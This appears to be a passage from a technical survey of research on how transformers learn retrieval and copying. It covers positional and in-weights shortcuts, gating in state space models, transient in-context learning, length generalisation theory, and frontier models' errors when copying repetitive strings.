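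This is more useful for showing the general form of a good training set than for choosing exact settings. It sets the unknown constant in the threshold to one, uses lengths below the four that the proof requires, and counts the computation per string but not how many strings training needs. Kawata and colleagues note that a different objective could have a different optimum.

### Two experiments and two kinds of error

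The first experiment used the same one-layer model and two gradient steps as the theory. Kawata and colleagues trained each model on 8,192 strings, with $\ell$ drawn uniformly from a range with endpoints between 3 and 15. For the 1,024 test strings, they used total lengths that had occurred in training but moved the first trigger, so that the two stretches of filler were unequal. These strings are demanding because the second trigger is always at a position where the model has learnt a positional link. They do not test whether the model works on longer strings than those in training.

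Accuracy rose as the longest training length increased. With more triggers, models needed a wider range before they succeeded, as the theorem predicts.

The wrong answers are at least as informative, because the theory predicts them. One error, which Kawata and colleagues call the pseudo-trigger error, is to return the token in the middle of the string, where the output would have been if the two stretches had been equally long. The other is to return the token at position $\ell_{\min}+2$, where $\ell_{\min}$ is the shortest training length, regardless of where the second trigger is.

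This leftmost-position error comes from one of the cross terms omitted from the formula above. That term links the trigger token to every position where an answer appeared in training. Its effect is strongest for the shortest strings, because of the factor $1/T$. It also shrinks as the number of triggers grows, so the error is most likely when there are few triggers.

Suppose a model has trained on lengths 3 to 8 and the test string has $\ell_1 = 9$ and $\ell_2 = 3$, so that $T = 15$. The right rule returns the token at position 11, the pseudo-trigger error returns the one at 8, and the leftmost-position error returns the one at 5. An evaluator can therefore tell from one wrong answer which shortcut better explains it. The earlier test string, with $T = 9$, does not separate the shortcuts, because both point to position 5. Kawata and colleagues' test avoids such overlaps because it leaves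 out the total length that goes with $\ell_{\min}$.

Pseudo-trigger errors were most common when the shortest and longest training lengths were close together, and both kinds became rarer as the longest length increased. The measured rates are slightly too high because Kawata and colleagues did not exclude cases where the token in the middle or leftmost position matched the correct answer.

The second experiment used a more ordinary transformer, with three layers of one head each, feed-forward networks and separate key and query weights. A standard optimiser, AdamW, trained all the weights together on 32,768 strings. The vocabulary had 32 tokens, including the trigger, and the training lengths ranged from 4 to 40. Again, more varied lengths raised accuracy on the rearranged strings and reduced errors of both kinds. The transition was more gradual than in the one-layer model.

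### How much the simplifications matter

Two of the theory's simplifications look harmless in light of the second experiment. In the theory, the model learns in two giant steps and is given the previous token. The three-layer model learned through many small updates and had to build the part of the circuit that finds the previous token. This could easily have favoured the shortcut, since the positional rule doesn't need the previous token, but the effect of variety remained. The transition was also smoother, as one would expect with many small updates, although the experiment does not isolate the cause.

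The experiment used only one trigger, so it could not test whether the threshold falls as $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. The constant in the threshold also matters, because if the threshold for one trigger were exactly 1, every distribution would pass, yet the three-layer models trained on narrow ranges still made positional errors. Training stopped once accuracy on familiar strings exceeded 90%, so the results show which rule the model learnt first, but not which it would have ended up with. The evidence consists of accuracy and error rates, which are a less direct guide to the mechanism than the plotted matrices of the one-layer model.

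Results from one-layer models may not carry over to deeper ones. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to classify the sum of five integers as odd or even. The models could take a shortcut by checking only whether the largest integer was odd or even. When Chou and Hoang raised the share of training examples on which this shortcut worked from 50% to 90%, the share of successful runs fell from 33% to zero for one-layer, one-head models but rose from zero to 77% for two-layer, two-head models. The two-layer models improved by the same amount when the shortcut was to check the first integer instead.

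Chou and Hoang suggest that the deeper models quickly fit the easy majority, and that the exceptions then supply most of the training signal. That explanation can't apply to Kawata and colleagues' data, which contain no exceptions. But Chou and Hoang's results show that one extra layer can reverse the effect of a change in the data, so it matters that the three-layer model changed in the direction the theory predicts.

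### If the model knows only distances

Both of Kawata and colleagues' models have a separate code for each absolute position. Many current language models instead use rotary encodings (RoPE), which make an attention score depend on how far apart two tokens are. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, compared the two on the purely positional task of returning the token a fixed number of steps back. They trained one-layer models on strings of 8 to 16 tokens. At length 48, with the answer one step back, the rotary model was right 83% of the time. The model with learnt absolute positions was right about 7% of the time, against 5% for guessing. Its codes for positions beyond 16 were never trained, so they held no information about where to look.

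In that task, looking a fixed distance back is the right rule. In trigger-output copying, the same ability could extend a shortcut to strings unlike those in training. If every training string has $\ell = 3$, the answer is always four steps before the second trigger. A rotary head could learn "four steps back" and apply it to strings of any length. It would then be wrong whenever the second stretch of filler was not three tokens long. A model with absolute codes would have no learnt link from an unfamiliar position, so the main positional term would drop out there.

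Varied lengths should be a stronger remedy with rotary encodings, because the answer is $\ell+1$ steps back, so no single distance fits all the strings. To use the middle rule, the model would first have to work out how long the string is. This is an inference from the two sets of results; neither group tested it. Kawata and colleagues leave relative encodings to future work.

Deeper rotary models can still pick up positional shortcuts. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes a multi-layer rotary model that, when trained to copy text, combined content matching with locating tokens by position. The positional part broke down beyond the training length. Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, found a similar difference between two tasks with the same structure. One task gives the model a number of steps to jump back,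 and the other gives it a letter that identifies which earlier pair to look for. Rotary models, including pretrained ones, handled the letter task on substantially longer inputs than the number task. Singh and colleagues' model did better on long strings, probably because it needed only one distance, whereas the number task requires many. So the absolute codes affect which positional shortcut a model can learn and where it fails, but the problem also occurs without them.

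### More data or more varied data

In an earlier theoretical paper, *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) found that the amount of data was the deciding factor. They studied a single attention layer that learns to imitate a target attention pattern, which depends partly on the tokens' positions and partly on their content. A positional solution has the lowest training error when there are few training examples for the size of the token vectors, but above a critical number of examples, a solution based on content (which they call semantic) does. The switch requires more examples when the target is more positional.

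Cui and colleagues identified the best solution but not which solution training would find. From random starting weights, their models could settle in either solution or get stuck elsewhere. Kawata and colleagues follow the training, though only for two steps, and their result does not depend on a shortage of data. The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. Cui and colleagues' positional solution gets part of the target wrong, and more examples expose the error. The middle rule makes no errors on its training data, so more examples of the same kind would reveal none.

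Practical systems show signs of the same dependence on layout. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) examined models that find relevant passages by comparing vectors. Models trained on texts with the answer mostly in one part did best when the answer was in that part, while those trained on evenly spread answers performed almost equally well wherever it was. In language models, a training method described in *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) reduced how much the attention heads that locate the answer depend on position relative to content, from a ratio of 1.15 to 0.72.

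The number of different tasks in training also affects whether a model memorises those tasks or learns a rule that works on new ones. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are tables giving the probability of each next symbol after the current one. With few tables, the model memorised them and used the context only to recognise which one was in use. With many, it formed an induction head and could handle tables it had never seen. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift towards generalising in several other settings as the number of training tasks grows.

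Gibson and colleagues found that, in an intermediate range, the model first learnt to generalise and then switched to memorising the tables as it trained on them further.

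## Answering from memory instead of the context

A model can also take a shortcut by skipping the search through the context and answering from its weights. If a key goes with the same value throughout training, this in-weights recall gives the same answers as retrieval. The two rules disagree only when the context contradicts the stored pair. Suppose C went with 3 in every training string:

| String | Retrieval from the context | In-weights recall |
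|---|---|---|
| A 2 C 3 F 9 C | 3 | 3 |
| A 2 C 8 F 9 C | 8 | 3 |

If every test string were like the one in the top row, a model could get a perfect score without ever having learnt to look anything up.

### Stored pairs against pairs in the context

Predicting ordinary text requires both memory and context, so a language model needs a way to choose between them. *Birth of a Transformer* studied this choice using strings that mostly follow the character-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's plays, which a model can memorise. Each string also contains a few trigger characters, each always followed by one particular character that the experimenters sampled anew for that string. A two-layer transformer learnt the stored frequencies first and formed an induction head later. When the triggers varied from string to string, the head responded to every repeated character, trigger or not, so the model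 often had two candidate answers. *Birth of a Transformer* reports that the model often chose the retrieved character when the stored frequencies made that character unlikely. This is sensible because an unlikely pair probably came from a trigger.

Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, derived a formula for the choice. They constructed a two-layer transformer whose feed-forward part stores the log-probability of each pair and whose induction head matches sharply. If the last token is $q$, the score of a candidate $v$ before the softmax is approximately

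$$\xi_v \approx \log \pi(v \mid q) + \tau\, \frac{f(v)}{\sum_{v'} f(v')}$$

where $\pi(v \mid q)$ is the stored probability that $v$ follows $q$, $f(v)$ is the number of times $v$ has followed $q$ in the context, and $\tau$ is the strength of the induction head. (This leaves out a small correction for strings that begin with $q$.)

Suppose the stored probability after C is 0.9 for 3 and 0.01 for 8. In "A 2 C 8 F 9 C", the whole context term goes to 8, so 8 scores higher than 3 if $\tau$ is greater than $\ln 90$, or about 4.5. If the context contained "C 8" twice and "C 3" once, 8 would gain only $\tau/3$ over 3, and $\tau$ would have to exceed 13.5. Because the formula uses shares, not counts, one "C 8" adds as much to the score of 8 as ten would if no other token follows C in the context.

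Wang and Sato then trained a two-layer model on pairs of capitals and countries and gave it prompts that paired one capital with two wrong countries. The model chose a country more often when it appeared more often, and its preference switched when the two counts were nearly equal. It was more likely to answer from memory when the counts were equal, as the formula predicts, because each country then gets only half of the context term. But it was also more likely to answer from memory when one country appeared almost every time, where the formula most favours the context, so the formula describes the trained model only partly at best.

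### Why gating delays retrieval

The gate in a state space model shrinks the model's running summary of the text at every step, so older tokens count for less. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Importance of Gating* that this decay can favour recall from memory even when the summary has enough room for the task. In their simplest task, there are $P$ items, each with a fixed label of +1 or −1. The context shows some of the items with their labels, with each label flipped with a small probability $\epsilon$. The correct answer is the label shown in the context, so retrieving it is always right, while recalling the fixed label is right with probability $1-\epsilon$.

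Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of the relevant item's signal that survives until the query. For a simplified one-layer model at the start of training, Tong and colleagues proved that

$$\frac{\text{growth rate of retrieval}}{\text{growth rate of recall}} = \frac{P\alpha^2}{(1-2\epsilon)(1+\alpha)^2}.$$

More items favour retrieval because it uses the same weight to read the label out of the summary for every item, so every example trains that weight. Recall needs something separate for each item, and only one example in $P$ trains it. Varied lengths favoured the induction rule in Kawata and colleagues' model for much the same reason. With 32 items and $\epsilon = 0.1$, retrieval grows faster if $\alpha$ is above about 0.19. If $\alpha$ is much lower, the model memorises the labels and its progress stalls. It escapes this plateau eventually, but the time it takes grows roughly as $1/(\alpha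 \log(1/\alpha))$, and $\alpha$ shrinks exponentially with the distance between the item and the query.

Full-sized models got stuck in the same way. Tong and colleagues trained 24-layer Mamba-2 models on lists of up to 512 key-value pairs from a fixed dictionary. Each value was eight tokens long, each with a 10% chance of differing from the dictionary, so a model that had memorised the dictionary perfectly would get a whole value right only $0.9^8 \approx 43\%$ of the time. The queries were about the earliest pairs in the list. With the standard gate settings, the model was still on the memorisation plateau after 100,000 training steps. It learnt to retrieve when the gating was weak enough at the start of training, and it learnt sooner with weaker gating.

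Their logic-rules task is closer to the practical task of picking a software tool from a list. Each rule, or clause, has a four-digit name and the form "if A, then B". The prompt lists up to 32 clauses, followed by a starting proposition and a goal, and the model has to output the name of a clause that applies and still leads to the goal. Tong and colleagues put such a clause, the oracle clause, at a random position in every training context, so the model could always read the answer. But they drew new names for only the first 10% of the clauses in each list. The other names stayed the same throughout training, so a model that had memorised them would be right about nine times in ten.

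Tong and colleagues used two tests to separate the strategies. In one, they left out the oracle clause, so the model could name it only from memory. In the other, they included the clause under a new name, which the model could only read from the context. Models with strong gating did well on the memory test but badly on the reading test for a long phase. Their reading improved later, and the stronger the gating, the longer this took. Models with very weak gating never fully memorised the names.

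Weak gating has a cost in long contexts, because items that don't match the query still add noise to the summary. Without any decay, the error rate of the simplified model with $d$-dimensional vectors and $\ell$ items is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell-1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 128$, this is close to zero for 8 items but 36% for 1,024, when guessing would give 50%. Decay suppresses most of this noise, along with any answer that is far from the query.

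To test length generalisation, Tong and colleagues trained models on lists of at most 8 clauses, with new names for every clause, and tested them on up to 128. Strongly gated models remained perfect well beyond the training length, while weakly gated ones got worse. However, this test put the most relevant clauses closest to the query, which suits strong gating, whereas the reading test put the renamed clause near the start of the list, which suits weak gating. The trade-off is therefore as much about the answer's distance from the query as about the length of the context.

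They also fine-tuned Mamba models with 1.5 billion parameters to call real software tools. Weakening the gates beforehand made the models moderately more accurate and less likely to call a tool that was not on the list. It had no apparent effect on how well the models handled longer lists.

### Comparing a network with four predictors

Gibson and colleagues' work on Markov chains showed that a network can memorise and still use the context. They compared the network with four reference predictors to find out when it was recognising one of its stored probability tables and when it was generalising. They took this approach from *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024). Each predictor is a fixed procedure that turns a string into probabilities for the next symbol. The two generalising predictors (Gen) use only the string, while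 the two memorising predictors (Mem) also use the training tables. Within each pair, one predictor uses how often each symbol occurs (one-point statistics), and the other uses how often each symbol follows each other symbol (two-point statistics).

For example, take the string "a b b a b b a b b" and two hypothetical training tables, one where the symbol changes at 90% of steps and one where it stays the same at 90% of steps.

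| Predictor | How it predicts the next symbol | Probability of a |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | By how often each symbol occurs in the string | 0.33 |
| 2-Gen | By what followed earlier b's in the string | 0.43 |
| 1-Mem | Weighs the stored tables by symbol frequencies, then uses their entries for b | 0.50 |
| 2-Mem | Weighs the stored tables by pairs of symbols, then uses their entries for b | 0.89 |

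The figure for 2-Gen includes a standard correction for small counts. Both tables produce a and b equally often in the long run, so 1-Mem cannot distinguish them. The pairs in the string are 81 times as likely under the first table as under the second, so 2-Mem relies almost entirely on the first and predicts a, even though b followed b three times out of five. If the string came from a new table, this would probably be a mistake.

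Gibson and colleagues measured how far the network's probabilities diverged from those of each predictor, at many points in training and for many values of $K$, the number of training tables. The predictor with the smallest divergence indicates the network's current strategy. Half of the test strings came from the training tables and half from new ones. The new tables are needed because 2-Gen and 2-Mem make nearly the same predictions on a long string from a training table.

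| Number of training tables | Closest predictor as training goes on |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | 1-Gen, then 1-Mem, then gradually 2-Mem |
| About 94 to 7,000 | 1-Gen, then abruptly 2-Gen, then eventually 2-Mem |
| More than about 7,000 | 1-Gen, then abruptly 2-Gen, which lasts |

The lower threshold results from a race between learning the 2-Gen circuit and memorising the tables. The circuit takes about as long to form regardless of the number of tables, but memorising takes longer when there are more of them. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving part of the network the identity of the table in use, the threshold rose tenfold. Both changes are in the direction a race would predict, which is strong evidence for this explanation.

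The upper threshold seems to reflect how many tables the network can store, but its value is an extrapolation. As $K$ rose, the network took longer to go from 2-Gen to the first signs of memorising, and the curve fitted to these times goes to infinity at a $K$ of about 7,000. An estimate based on the share of tables the network had memorised gave about 5,000.

The method has limits when predictors resemble each other or when a network mixes strategies. With many tables, 1-Gen and 1-Mem both come close to giving every symbol equal probability, so a network can appear to match both. Park and colleagues found that a weighted mixture of the four predictors reproduced their network's output almost exactly, so a network between two stages may be following both strategies to some extent. They also tested more directly for the use of two-point statistics by shuffling the string. Shuffling preserves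 the string's symbol frequencies but not its pairs, so a network that uses only the frequencies should make much the same predictions afterwards.

### Retrieval that appears and then fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues found a similar change before Gibson and colleagues saw 2-Gen give way to 2-Mem. They reported it in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), using a task closer to associative recall. In-context learning means learning a task from the prompt without any change to the model's weights, and in this experiment it amounts to retrieval. The context contains eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and the model has to label a ninth image. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the model can copy their label. But each character also keeps its label throughout training, so the model can memorise the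 label instead.

To test retrieval, Singh and colleagues gave the characters new labels, 0 or 1, at random in each context. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined with further training, while the error on the training task kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, and so had seen only the rise. The table shows how changes to the model and data affected the fading:

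| Change | Effect on retrieval |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Longer vectors | Higher peak, slower fading |
| More characters | Higher peak, slower fading |
| More images of each character, from 10 to 20 | Higher peak, faster fading |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | Later peak, slower fading |
| A few characters extremely common | Retrieval never appears |
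| A moderate penalty on large weights | No fading within the experiment |

Singh and colleagues did not test large language models. They suggest that the large vocabulary and uneven word frequencies of natural text may delay the effect in such models.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied what replaces retrieval. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with two labelled images in each context. In their Flip test, the two images swap their usual labels, so retrieval gives the label in the context and memory gives the one from training. Early in training, the model followed the context, but later it followed its memory almost every time. Even then, it barely beat guessing when the correct label was missing from the context, so it had learnt a hybrid rule rather than pure in-weights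 recall. Under this rule, the model looks for the remembered label anywhere in the context and copies it.

Suppose again that C always went with 3 in training. Given "A 2 C 8 F 3 C", the hybrid rule copies the 3 next to F. The string "A 2 C 8 F 9 C" from the start of this section contains no 3 to copy, so a conflict test made only of such strings could miss the hybrid rule.

The hybrid rule competes with retrieval but also helps it to form, because both use nearly the same second layer. During the switch, the changes are mainly in the first layer, where heads shift their attention from the previous token to the current one. When Singh and colleagues trained a new model with random labels in every context, so that only retrieval could work, it learnt very slowly. When they gave it the second layer of a model that had ended up with the hybrid rule, it learnt quickly. Fresh pairings therefore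 rule out recall but can also make retrieval harder to learn. The hybrid rule has to help early, because once a model had fully learnt it, retrieval did not appear even on data that allowed it.

Retrieval lasted when the context contained an exact copy of the query image rather than another drawing of the same character. Singh and colleagues had predicted this from a small mathematical model, in which the rule that forms faster also lasts if it is eventually as accurate as its rival. Matching two different drawings is harder than linking a drawing to a fixed label, and an exact copy removes that disadvantage. The Markov-chain results fit this account, because a network that has memorised the tables predicts their strings better than 2-Gen does. In most key-value tasks, the query is an exact copy of the key, which should make retrieval less likely to fade, but these experiments did not test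 such tasks.

### Memorisation or algorithm

Researchers disagree about which of these strategies explains in-context learning in large language models. In 2024, Golchin and colleagues found that when examples in the prompt improved a model's performance, that performance correlated strongly with how much of the test data the model had memorised. Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, describe induction heads as a general algorithm. In *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025), Niu, Dutta and colleagues tested both views on Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, and on several of Meta's Llama models.

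Four of their six tasks use random tokens, which makes it practically impossible for the answers to have been in the training data:

- In literal copying, a random sequence occurs twice and the model has to supply its last token the second time.
- In copying with gaps, different random tokens interrupt the sequence each time.
- In word index, the model has to work out from examples which position in a list to copy from.
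- In word content, it has to label a sequence according to which of several tokens it contains.

The other two tasks, word translation and a counterfactual, also need stored knowledge. In the counterfactual, Canada and Germany have switched capitals, Canada's capital is now Berlin, and the model has to name Germany's. It has to recall Ottawa, which is not in the prompt, and go against the association between Germany and Berlin.

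Every Pythia model with at least 410 million parameters scored 93% or more on literal copying, so memorised text cannot explain how they copy. But accuracy was lower for rarer tokens. Niu and colleagues estimated rarity from a token's number in the vocabulary, since the software that builds the vocabulary tends to add common tokens first. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the correlation between this number and accuracy was −0.76. The accuracy gap between common and rare tokens was widest when copying first appeared. It narrowed until about step 20,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then levelled off. The gap was similar in models of different sizes.

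Other changes to the task affected accuracy. With sequences of 20 tokens, the same model copied perfectly without gaps but got only 65% right when ten random tokens interrupted each sequence. In the word-index task with lists of four, it was right 78% of the time for the first position and 90% for the last, but less than 30% for the two in between. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is a form of generalisation that still depends on the statistics of the training data, rather than memorisation or a symbolic algorithm.

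Their results show that models don't copy all tokens equally well. They are weaker evidence that the models haven't learnt a copying algorithm, because a model could apply the right matching rule to rare tokens and still fail if training had given those tokens poor vectors. Rarity may not fully explain the differences, since models copied common whole words better than tokens from any part of the numbered vocabulary. That includes the part that should contain the most common tokens, many of which are fragments of words.

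## Repeated items, where content matching becomes the shortcut

Fresh pairings stop a model from answering from its weights, but it can still retrieve the wrong item from the context. If it searches by matching content, it can go wrong whenever the same content occurs more than once. Content matching is the right rule in trigger-output copying, where the shortcut is to return the middle token, but it becomes the shortcut in whole-string copying with repeated tokens, where the model should rely on position instead.

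### Copying 0110111

Suppose a model has to copy 0110111 and finds each new token by looking up its last three output tokens in the source. After it outputs 011, it finds that sequence in two places, followed by 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

| Copied so far | Last three tokens | Positions in the source | What follows there | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | 011 | 1–3 and 4–6 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
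| 0110 | 110 | 2–4 | 1 | 1 |
| 01101 | 101 | 3–5 | 1 | 1 |
| 011011 | 011 | 1–3 and 4–6 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 0110111 | 111 | 5–7 | End of string | End of string |

The correct next token after 011 is 0 in one row and 1 in another, so a rule that looks only at the last three tokens must get at least one of them wrong. A model that always took the earliest match would output 0110110110... without end, while one that always took the latest match would output 0111 and stop.

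Position removes the ambiguity, because after $k$ copied tokens the next one is always source token $k+1$. If the source has $n$ tokens and a one-token separator follows it, the token to copy is always $n$ places back, or seven in this example. But $n$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to work out how far back to look.

Matching more than three tokens helps only up to a point, because any fixed number fails when a run of identical tokens is long enough. Small vocabularies also make repeats common by chance. In a random string of 1,000 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, the chance that some five-letter sequence repeats is about 4%. In a random string of 1,000 binary digits, sequences have to be about 24 digits long before a repeat is that unlikely.

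In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues found that small transformers trained to copy short strings often failed on longer ones that contained repeats. In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies very long strings by matching the last few tokens, provided that no sequence of that length occurs twice. Their construction follows a right rule if the task definition includes this condition, but it is a shortcut if the definition allows any string.

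### Only, first and last occurrences

Retrieval has a similar problem when the queried key occurs more than once, because the task must then specify which occurrence counts. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, studied ten versions of retrieval and copying and worked out which ones a transformer should be able to learn from short strings and still perform on longer ones. Half require the token to the right of the key or a copy in the original order, and the other half require the token to the left or a copy in reverse.

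| Task | String | Answer to the right, or forward copy | Answer to the left, or reversed copy | Guarantee for longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key occurs once | A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| First occurrence of the key | A 2 C 3 F 9 C 8 D 1 C | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Last occurrence before the query | A 2 C 3 F 9 C 8 D 1 C | 8 | 9 | No |
| Copying without repeats | 8 3 6 1 9 | 8 3 6 1 9 | 9 1 6 3 8 | Yes |
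| Copying with repeats | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 0 | No |

The guarantee depends on whether someone can write a program for the task in C-RASP[pos], a small language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. At every position in the string, the program computes true-or-false values and whole numbers. Its main operation counts the positions so far that have a given property, such as containing a C. It can add, subtract and compare counts at the same position. It can use position only by checking repeating patterns, such as odd and even, and by looking for tokens within a fixed distance, such as one step back. The same program must work for strings of every length.

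In 2025, Huang and colleagues proved, under an idealised model of training, that transformers with absolute position codes or none generalise to longer strings on any task that has such a program. They did not prove that transformers must fail to generalise on tasks without one, but their models failed on every such task they tested.

For a key that occurs once, the program is a formal version of the induction circuit. With $x_i$ for the token at position $i$, it has three steps:

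$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{PRED}_a(i)&:\quad x_{i-1} = a\\
\mathrm{PAIR}_{ab}(i)&:\quad x_j = b \text{ and } \mathrm{PRED}_a(j) \text{ for some } j \le i\\
\mathrm{NEXT}_b(i)&:\quad \mathrm{PAIR}_{ab}(i) \text{ for } a = x_i
\end{aligned}
$$

At the end of "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", only $\mathrm{NEXT}_3$ is true, because 3 is the only token that has followed a C. If the string also contains "C 8", $\mathrm{NEXT}_8$ is true as well, and the program no longer gives a single answer. To retrieve from the first C, the program needs an extra step that marks the first occurrence of each token, so that it can ignore pairs whose key is unmarked.

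No similar step can mark the last C. Whether a C is the last one depends on later tokens, which the model has not yet read when it processes that C. The program can number each C as it processes it, and at the end it has the total. But it can compare two counts only if they belong to the same position, so it cannot check which C's number equals the total. That is the intuition, while the proof shows that such a program would also solve a problem that Huang and colleagues had already proved impossible in the language.

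In the proof for copying with repeats, Alice holds the first half of a string and Bob holds the second. Any task with a program requires only a short message between them, whose length grows with the logarithm of the string's length. Copying an arbitrary string requires a much longer message. If Alice holds 100 binary digits, she has to send all 100 bits, whereas a count up to 100 takes only seven. This argument doesn't apply to strings without repeats, because they can't be longer than the vocabulary. The guarantee for copying them therefore holds only up to that length.

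Retrieving from the last occurrence is equivalent to the flip-flop task, on which Liu and colleagues had earlier found that transformers make persistent, sporadic errors. In that task, the string is a list of instructions to write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, and the model has to give the most recently written bit. The same problem arises when a computer program sets a variable several times. The right rule has to use content matching to find all the places where the variable is set, and their order to determine which value is current.

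### Fine-tuned and pretrained models

To test the theory, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on the tasks, using strings of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. In the longer retrieval strings, they put every earlier occurrence of the key in the first half, far from the query. GPT-2 has a separate vector for each position, so they shifted the position numbers by a random amount in training to ensure that the model was trained on every position used in the test.

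Accuracy stayed perfect on the six tasks with a program and fell on the four without one. Veitsman and colleagues counted only training runs in which the error had fallen to zero, so incomplete training does not explain the failures. On those four tasks, the model had learnt a rule that worked for strings of up to 100 tokens but failed on longer ones.

Small transformers trained from scratch gave the same pattern on inputs up to three times their training length, except that models with rotary encodings did not generalise perfectly when Veitsman and colleagues trained them directly to copy strings without repeats. A rotary model trained on single retrievals did copy such strings when the team applied it repeatedly. These models could therefore implement the right rule, but direct training on copying did not reliably produce it.

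Veitsman and colleagues tested pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, without fine-tuning them. They gave the models strings of 10 to 50 characters after a few worked examples. The models were always better at retrieving the token to the right of a key than the one to the left, and better at copying forwards than backwards. The theory predicts no such differences, and fine-tuning GPT-2 on each task largely removed them.

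Veitsman and colleagues attribute the difference to ordinary text, which gives models far more training in predicting the next token than the previous one. To find the token to the left, a model needs a variant of the induction head that they call an anti-induction head. This head attends to the earlier C itself, where the previous-token head has already stored the token that came before C. Removing the induction heads ruined forward copying but barely affected backward copying, while removing the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect.

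The pretrained models also copied strings with repeats almost perfectly but did poorly at retrieving from the first occurrence of a key. This doesn't contradict the theory, even though its guarantee covers only the first-occurrence task. The guarantee concerns strings longer than those in training, and 50 characters is short by the standards of pretraining. It also doesn't predict which of the learnable tasks a model will pick up from ordinary text.

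The models did make errors when copying longer passages with repeats. Veitsman and colleagues generated paragraphs of about 500 tokens in the style of lorem ipsum, the mock Latin used as filler text, with many repeated words and sentences. The models made scattered mistakes on these paragraphs, but with the same prompts they copied paragraphs of similar length from recent research papers without error.

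Veitsman and colleagues called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different points in the paragraph. Almost every error began at an ambiguous token. In one example, the paragraph ended with "magnam" and a full stop, but "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier. The model wrote "velit" and then repeated part of an earlier sentence before it stopped, as it would if it were matching content and had chosen the wrong match.

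The paragraphs averaged about 72 distinct tokens, of which about 32 were ambiguous. An ambiguous token has to occur at least twice, so these 32 probably made up well over half of the running text, and many errors would have started at them by chance. But almost no errors started at other tokens, which is hard to explain without content matching.

### Exact copying by frontier models in 2026

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* reports tests of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus on much longer strings, run between 11 and 14 June 2026. One test used binary strings of 128 to 4,095 tokens with repetition at every scale. Each string starts as a random digit and grows by repeatedly placing a new random digit between two copies of the string so far, so 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. Another binary test used strings that were 95% a and 5% b.

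In a more practical test, the models had to rewrite a list of 200 to 500 sensor readings as a Python list without changing any number. The readings came from simulated signals, such as waves and pulses, that repeated every 2 to 10 values.

All five models failed on a substantial share of the strings, and their accuracy fell as the strings grew longer, often to well below 50%. For the binary tests, the researchers chose symbols that each model encodes as single tokens, so odd tokenization cannot explain those failures. Qwen3-8B, an open model, still failed after they fine-tuned it on binary copying.

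The fall with length is weaker evidence of a wrong rule than it seems, because only a perfect copy counted. A model that got 99.9% of tokens right, with independent errors, would copy 1,000 tokens perfectly 37% of the time and 2,000 tokens only 14% of the time. A separate experiment on repetition avoids this problem by keeping the length at 1,000 tokens. The researchers took a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 tokens, repeated it to fill the string, and then flipped each token with probability $p$. A block of $m$ tokens survives intact with probability

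$$(1-p)^m.$$

About 92% of blocks of four survive when $p$ is 0.02, and about 32% when $p$ is 0.25. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately as more blocks survived, at every block length.

Content matching explains this well. At $p = 0.02$, the string has about 20 flipped tokens, and the tokens before each flip also occur in many intact blocks, where the usual token follows. A model that copied whatever token most often followed the matching tokens would write the usual token in place of the flipped one. More flips make the blocks differ from one another, which gives the model more ways to find its place in the string. The experiment separates the effect of repetition from that of length, but it does not show which of these errors the models made.

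The published settings list no tools, so the models apparently had to write out each copy themselves. The researchers also limited or turned off reasoning before the answer, setting Gemini's thinking level to low and disabling thinking for DeepSeek and Qwen. A model that can run code could copy the string with a short program, and Veitsman and colleagues suggest using such tools where exact copies matter.

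In October 2026, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, reported a similar contrast. They gave frontier models strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random letters almost perfectly but often failed on long runs of the same letter, either stopping early or carrying on far too long. Qwen3.5, asked to copy 300 b's, produced 79,984 characters. (Text-processing software may merge several identical letters into one token, which could make these strings harder for a reason unrelated to the copying rule.)

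When every letter in the source string is the same, finding the right letter is trivial, and the only difficulty is stopping at the right point. If the string is 300 b's long, the model has to write another b after 299 and end the answer after 300, but the last few tokens look the same in both cases.

### What transformers can represent and what they learn

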